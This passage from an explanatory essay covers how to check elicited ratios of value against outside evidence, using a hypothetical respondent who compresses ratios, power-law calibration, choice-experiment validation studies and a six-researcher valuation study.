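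A researcher might allow for each of Nora's ratios being wrong by a factor of two in either direction. D would then be worth between about 16 and 63 As, far below the true value of 1,000, and the cautious rule would still take the forty As. If the researcher also allowed that Nora might report square roots, the range would extend to 1,000, but its lower end would remain below 40, so the cautious rule would still take the As.

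The researcher does better if she chooses the option that limits how much she could lose by being wrong. Suppose she thinks D is worth between 31.6 and 1,000 As. She could lose at most the value of 8.4 As by taking D, and up to 960 by taking the 40 As, so she takes D. But she would include 1,000 in the range only if she already suspected Nora of compressing her ratios, and Nora's answers give her no reason to suspect this.

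## Checking elicited values against outside evidence

Nora's answers agree with one another perfectly, so a researcher can't tell from them alone that she compresses her ratios. To validate her values, the researcher needs to compare them with something else, such as measured lengths, later choices, or her reaction when she sees what the values imply, though each of these can also mislead.

### Reliability sets a ceiling

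Psychologists have a similar problem with tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that doesn't come from random error. They often estimate it by giving the test twice and correlating the results. Its validity is how closely its scores correlate with a criterion, an outside measure of whatever the test is for. If the errors in the two are independent, then

correlation with the criterion ≤ √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the criterion).

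We can treat each score as a stable part plus an independent random error. The errors spread out both sets of scores without making the measure and the criterion rise and fall together, which weakens the correlation. The observed correlation equals the correlation between the stable parts multiplied by the square root above. Since the stable parts can't correlate at more than 1, the observed correlation can't exceed that square root.

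Suppose elicited values have a reliability of 0.8, but people's real choices vary so much from month to month that their reliability is only 0.5. The highest possible correlation between the two is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then understate how well they agree, because it implies that their stable parts correlate at 0.5/0.63, or about 0.79.

High reliability raises the maximum possible correlation between elicited values and outside evidence, but the actual correlation can still be low. Someone who valued research papers by their word counts would get the same values every time, with no cycles in her preferences and ratios that multiplied correctly, but her values would be a poor guide to what the papers achieved.

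The ceiling no longer holds if the errors are related. An anchor that raises some people's valuations may also raise their answers when they are asked, a minute later, how much they intend to pay. The two answers could then correlate above the ceiling even if both were badly wrong.

A perfect correlation can also hide a large error. The logarithms of Nora's values are exactly half the logarithms of the true values, so the two sets of logarithms have a correlation of 1. A researcher also has to compare the sizes of the values.

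Tests of coherence and reliability both compare a person's answers with her other answers, and both are best at detecting random error. But answers can have either property without the other. The respondent who doubled every ratio would contradict herself in the same way each time, so she is perfectly reliable but incoherent. The method that shuffles the items and answers according to the shuffled order is coherent in every run but has zero reliability.

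### Lengths, areas and quantities

The most direct test uses items whose true ratios the researcher can measure. The psychologist Stanley Stevens asked people to judge how many times as bright or heavy one thing was as another. He concluded that their answers follow a power law,

reported ratio = (true ratio)^β.

Nora's β is 0.5. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) reviews a long series of experiments in which β depended on the design of the questions as well as on what people were judging. β tends to be smaller when the items cover a wider range, and one early review attributed about a third of the variance in Stevens's published exponents to range alone. β also tends to be larger when the reference item is near the middle of the range than at either end. Most of this evidence comes from averages over groups, and the power law fits averages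 better than it fits individuals.

People also depart from the power law in ways that a consistency check can partly detect. Someone asked to double the brightness of a light and then triple the result should end with the same light as when asked for six times the original. Experiments have rejected this rule for every quantity tested, including loudness, brightness and the size of circles. A constant times a power of the true ratio fits many people's answers better. The constant makes their answers inconsistent, like those of the respondent who doubled every ratio, so a consistency check can detect it. The same check misses the distortion from the power, which doesn't make answers inconsistent.

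In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri separated such distortions from random errors in a ratio estimation experiment and found that the distortions caused most of the inconsistency. This weakens the argument that small inconsistencies imply small hidden errors, because it treats inconsistency as a sample of random error.

### Calibrating Nora

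A researcher who knows how Nora misjudges measurable things can try to correct her judgements of value:

1. Ask her about items with known ratios. She says that a line 4 times as long as another is 2 times as long, that an area 25 times as large is 5 times as large, and that a pile with 100 times as many beans has 10 times as many.
2. Take logarithms. The true ratios become 0.60, 1.40 and 2.00, and her answers become 0.30, 0.70 and 1.00.
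3. Fit the line log(reported) = β log(true). Every answer gives β = 0.5.
4. Raise her ratios of value to the power 1/β, which here means squaring them. Her 3.16 for B to A becomes 10, and her 31.6 for D to A becomes 1,000.

The foundation would now take one D over forty As. Real answers would fit less exactly, and small errors in β would change the corrected value a lot. An estimate of 0.45 would make D worth about 2,150 As, and an estimate of 0.55 about 530. Squaring also magnifies errors in the answers. If Nora carelessly said 47 instead of 31.6, an error of about 50 per cent, the corrected value would be about 2,200 instead of 1,000.

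The correction works only if she distorts values the same way she distorts lines and beans. Suppose another respondent has a β of 0.5 for lines but 0.8 for values. He reports a true ratio of 1,000 as 251, about a quarter of the correct figure. Correcting with the β for lines squares this to 63,000, which is 63 times the correct figure, so calibration makes his estimate much less accurate.

The range effect is a reason to expect such differences. Gavin Leech's values for 15 research documents spanned more than twelve orders of magnitude, far more than the lengths of lines on a screen can. If β shrinks as the range grows, a correction based on lines will be too weak for values like his. The populations of villages and countries cover a wider range than lines do, but a respondent may get those ratios wrong because she doesn't know the populations. The researcher could then mistake her ignorance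 for compression.

A researcher can make the check more like the real task by asking about multiples of the same good. If Nora says that forty As are worth 6.3 times as much as one, she is probably compressing ratios of value too, since 6.3 is about the square root of 40. But she may believe that the fortieth A adds less than the first, in which case squaring her answer to correct for compression would replace her view with the researcher's.

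### What people go on to choose

Health economists have compared people's survey choices with what they did later. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found only eight such studies, although choice experiments were already widely used. Tests of internal validity were far more common. Of 112 health choice experiments published in 2015, 49 per cent included at least one.

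In the six studies with enough data, the surveys correctly predicted 75 per cent of 844 decisions about matters like vaccination. In about two thirds of the wrong predictions, someone was expected to accept a service but did not. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) later combined ten studies.

| | Quaife and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
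|---|---|---|
| Studies combined | 6 | 10 |
| Correct predictions for people who accepted | 88% | 89% |
| Correct predictions for people who declined | 34% | 52% |

Suppose 20 of 100 people would accept a new vaccine. At the rates in the second column, a survey would correctly identify about 18 of them, but it would also predict that 38 of the other 80 would accept. A clinic that relied on the survey would order 56 doses. The answers could pass every coherence test and still overpredict acceptance, because people may consistently overstate their willingness to act when they don't have to follow through.

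These are averages over very different studies. Predictions of acceptance were better for prevention, such as vaccines and screening, than for treatment. Researchers often failed to follow up everyone who took the survey. If they lost track of more of the people who declined the care than of those who accepted it, the surveys would look more accurate than they were.

For someone who wants ratios of value, the more serious limitation is that accepting or declining shows only which option a person values more. A foundation using Nora's values would choose correctly between one D and five As, so its choice would not reveal her error. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed tested whether people's trade-offs between features, such as cost against risk, matched their behaviour. A researcher could test this by varying real prices or quantities and finding where people switch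 options.

Real choices can also be mistakes, as when a man keeps using a toaster that shocks him. Choices are a suitable criterion for predicting demand, but they aren't enough to establish what is good for the person choosing.

### Predicted and experienced outcomes

If the target is experienced welfare, the researcher can ask people how good or bad an outcome will be, then ask them again while it is happening. Asking after it is over introduces errors of memory. The colonoscopy patients remembered the longer procedure as less bad, so a check against their memories would have favoured the one with more pain.

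People mostly experience the options they chose, which the optimiser's curse makes disappointing on average. A researcher who asked people only about the holidays they had picked could mistake this disappointment for evidence of general optimism. Assigning holidays at random would avoid the problem, though few people would agree to it.

A patient's ratings may not mean the same thing before and after she becomes disabled. Suppose she predicts that life with a disability will be 3 out of 10 and later rates it 7. She may have adapted to the disability, which would mean her prediction was wrong, or she may have started comparing herself with other patients instead of with healthy people, which would mean she is using the scale differently.

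### Asking people to judge their own contradictions

Considered preferences are harder to observe than choices or pain, but researchers can get closer to them by showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they stand by them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. When two of a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed the student both on a computer and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either choice, both or neither.

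To measure how often the prompt alone led students to revise their choices, the researchers also asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session revised conflicting choices 46 per cent of the time and choices that agreed 1.9 per cent of the time. By the end of that session, preference cycles had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible cases, and other inconsistencies from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

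This is good evidence that students regarded many of their contradictions as mistakes, but weaker evidence that the revised choices were right. In the researchers' statistical model, the variance of random error fell by about 70 per cent, while average risk aversion did not clearly change. If the students had been systematically too cautious or too bold at the start, they probably still were at the end. The low rate of revision for consistent choices could mean either that those choices were right or that students saw no reason to question them.

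In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants whether they wanted a rule, such as transitivity, to make some choices between lotteries for them. Participants chose six standard rules about 85 per cent of the time. They chose deliberately unappealing opposites of those rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. Yet people who had chosen a rule then broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had chosen, they changed the choices in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third.

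More recent studies suggest that whether people treat a violation as a mistake depends on the rule and on how researchers ask. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it from a smaller set containing it. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

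In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the unappealing rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also showed some participants exactly when each lottery would pay more than the other, as in this example.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
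| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. By the rule that a higher chance of a good prize is better, a person should choose the first. But someone who chooses it has a 20 per cent chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly choose the second.

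Across four rules, Herweg and colleagues classified nearly 70 per cent of the clearly interpretable violations as intentional, because people kept their choices and finally rejected the rule. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one in the example. Herweg and colleagues' result for transitivity conflicts with that of Bayle and colleagues, so it is too early to say which violations people would generally want to correct. Repairing an intentional violation makes the elicited utility a worse record of the person's considered preferences.

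None of these procedures would help Nora, who has no contradictions to reconsider. A researcher could instead tell her that her values imply forty As are better than one D, and ask whether she agrees. She might then realise that her ratios were too small. But she might also defer to the computer, or underestimate the difference between A and D again.

### Methods with different biases

When no outside measure is available, a second elicitation method can partly substitute for one. Comparing the two methods' results is most useful if there is reason to think the second method avoids the first one's bias. For example, the trade-off method cancels out the distorted probabilities that affect ordinary questions about gambles.

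*Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method* describes an experiment designed on this principle. Participants rated a grey disk by magnitude estimation, by ratio estimation or on a graphic scale. In the first two methods participants judge ratios, but only magnitude estimation requires them to multiply and divide in their heads. If these two methods give different results, the arithmetic is a likely cause. A difference between magnitude estimation and the graphic scale would be harder to explain, because those methods differ in more ways.

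A suitable second method for Nora would have her make choices instead of stating ratios. The researcher could offer her one D or ten As, then one D or a hundred As, and continue until she switched from D to the As. If she switched at about 1,000, her original ratio of 31.6 would be in doubt. If she switched at about 30, the two methods would agree, but they could still share an error, such as a mistaken belief about what D achieved.

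### Ranges and coverage

Respondents can also give a range instead of a single ratio. After his 2022 study, Sempere changed the extractor to accept answers such as "1 to 10". Coverage is the share of such ranges that contain the criterion. If someone gives 80 per cent ranges for 50 known ratios, about 40 should contain the true ratio. Chance variation would usually leave the count between 34 and 46, so a count of 25 would show that the ranges are too narrow.

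Suppose Nora gives a range for each ratio, from half to twice her usual answer. For a true ratio of 10, her range is 1.6 to 6.3, and for 1,000 it is 16 to 63. None of the six ranges for her four items contains the true ratio, so their coverage is zero, even though their middles are perfectly consistent.

Good coverage isn't enough either. A respondent could give a range from nearly zero to a trillion for four out of every five questions and a far too narrow range for the fifth. Her coverage would be about 80 per cent, but her ranges would be useless, so a researcher should also check how wide they are.

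A researcher can calculate a range from the inconsistencies in someone's answers instead of asking for one, but the calculated range only measures how precisely the answers determine a single value, assuming that the errors are random. When Moss reanalysed Sempere's data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Leech's valuation of Shannon's paper ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the reference item. The same calculation for Nora would give an interval of zero width at 31.6, because her answers are perfectly consistent.

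### An order for the checks

The checks detect different errors, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

| Check | Independent slips | An anchor affecting one session | Nora's compression | A false belief about an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Mostly, if there are spare questions | Rarely | No | No |
| The same questions weeks later | Yes | If the effect has faded | No | No |
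| A second method | Yes, but mixed with other differences | If used in another session | If it doesn't ask for ratios | Rarely |
| Items with known ratios | Yes | Sometimes | If it affects both kinds of item | No |
| An outside measure of the target | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it measures sizes and not just order | Yes |

The cheaper checks can come first, and the expensive ones can concentrate on comparisons that could change a decision:

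1. Decide what "value" means and tell the respondents, because no later check can make up for asking about the wrong target.
2. Ask more questions than the values require, and mix in items with known ratios.
3. Look for contradictions, and ask respondents to explain the large ones before suggesting a correction.
4. Repeat some of the questions a few weeks later.
5. Estimate each person's β and see whether correcting for it changes the decision.
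6. Ask about the most important pairs in another way.
7. Compare the final values with outside evidence that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last condition matters because the data used to calibrate a correction can't also be evidence that it works. If a researcher chooses β to make Nora's answers match ten known ratios, the researcher needs other ratios to test the correction.

Moss advises respondents not to aim for consistency in the second step. If they remember earlier answers and calculate the rest, their answers will depend on the order of the questions and contain less independent information. He would also allow cyclic answers and repeat some questions, and Sempere's merge sort does neither. Following his advice makes the raw answers look less consistent but the checks more informative.

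### Six researchers, six scales

Sempere's 2022 study had no outside criterion, but readers can still compare each researcher's consistency to their agreement with the others. Moss estimated the random error in each person's answers, which the table converts into a typical factor. He measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 if two people give identical values and lower if their values differ in order or scale. The last column gives each person's average coefficient with the other five.

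| Researcher | Typical inconsistency | Average agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Misha Yagudin | Factor of 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Jaime Sevilla | Factor of 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Factor of 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Linch Zhang | Factor of 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Gavin Leech | Factor of 9.2 | 0.68 |
| Fin Moorhouse | Factor of 2.8 | 0.51 |

Leech was by far the least consistent on this measure, although he had taken the most care. Removing four extreme answers brought him level with the others. Despite his inconsistency, he and Yagudin agreed more closely than any other pair, at 0.91. Moorhouse was nearly as consistent as most of the group but agreed with the others least, and with Leech at only 0.40. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but in this group consistency was a poor guide to who agreed with whom.

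Moss was impressed by the overall agreement of 0.70, while Sempere worried about the differences in scale. Both reactions are reasonable, because the researchers ranked the documents in broadly similar orders but disagreed about how far apart in value they were. The agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, since all six researchers belonged to the same movement and could have shared the same mistakes.

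If Moorhouse had agreed with Leech about every document but compressed the ratios with a β of 0.4, Leech's range of 12.6 orders of magnitude would have shrunk to about 5, close to Moorhouse's 5.1. Leech might equally have been exaggerating, or the two might have disagreed about the documents. Asking both about items with known ratios would help to separate these explanations. If their answers showed the same β, the difference in their ranges would be less likely to come from how they use numbers.

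Leech also gave reasons that someone could check separately. In a comment on the study, he defended valuing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* eleven orders of magnitude above a wiki stub. He estimated that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these factors gives 10¹¹. The importance of the issue is as hard to verify as the original valuation, but someone could check his readership estimate against sales figures and page views.
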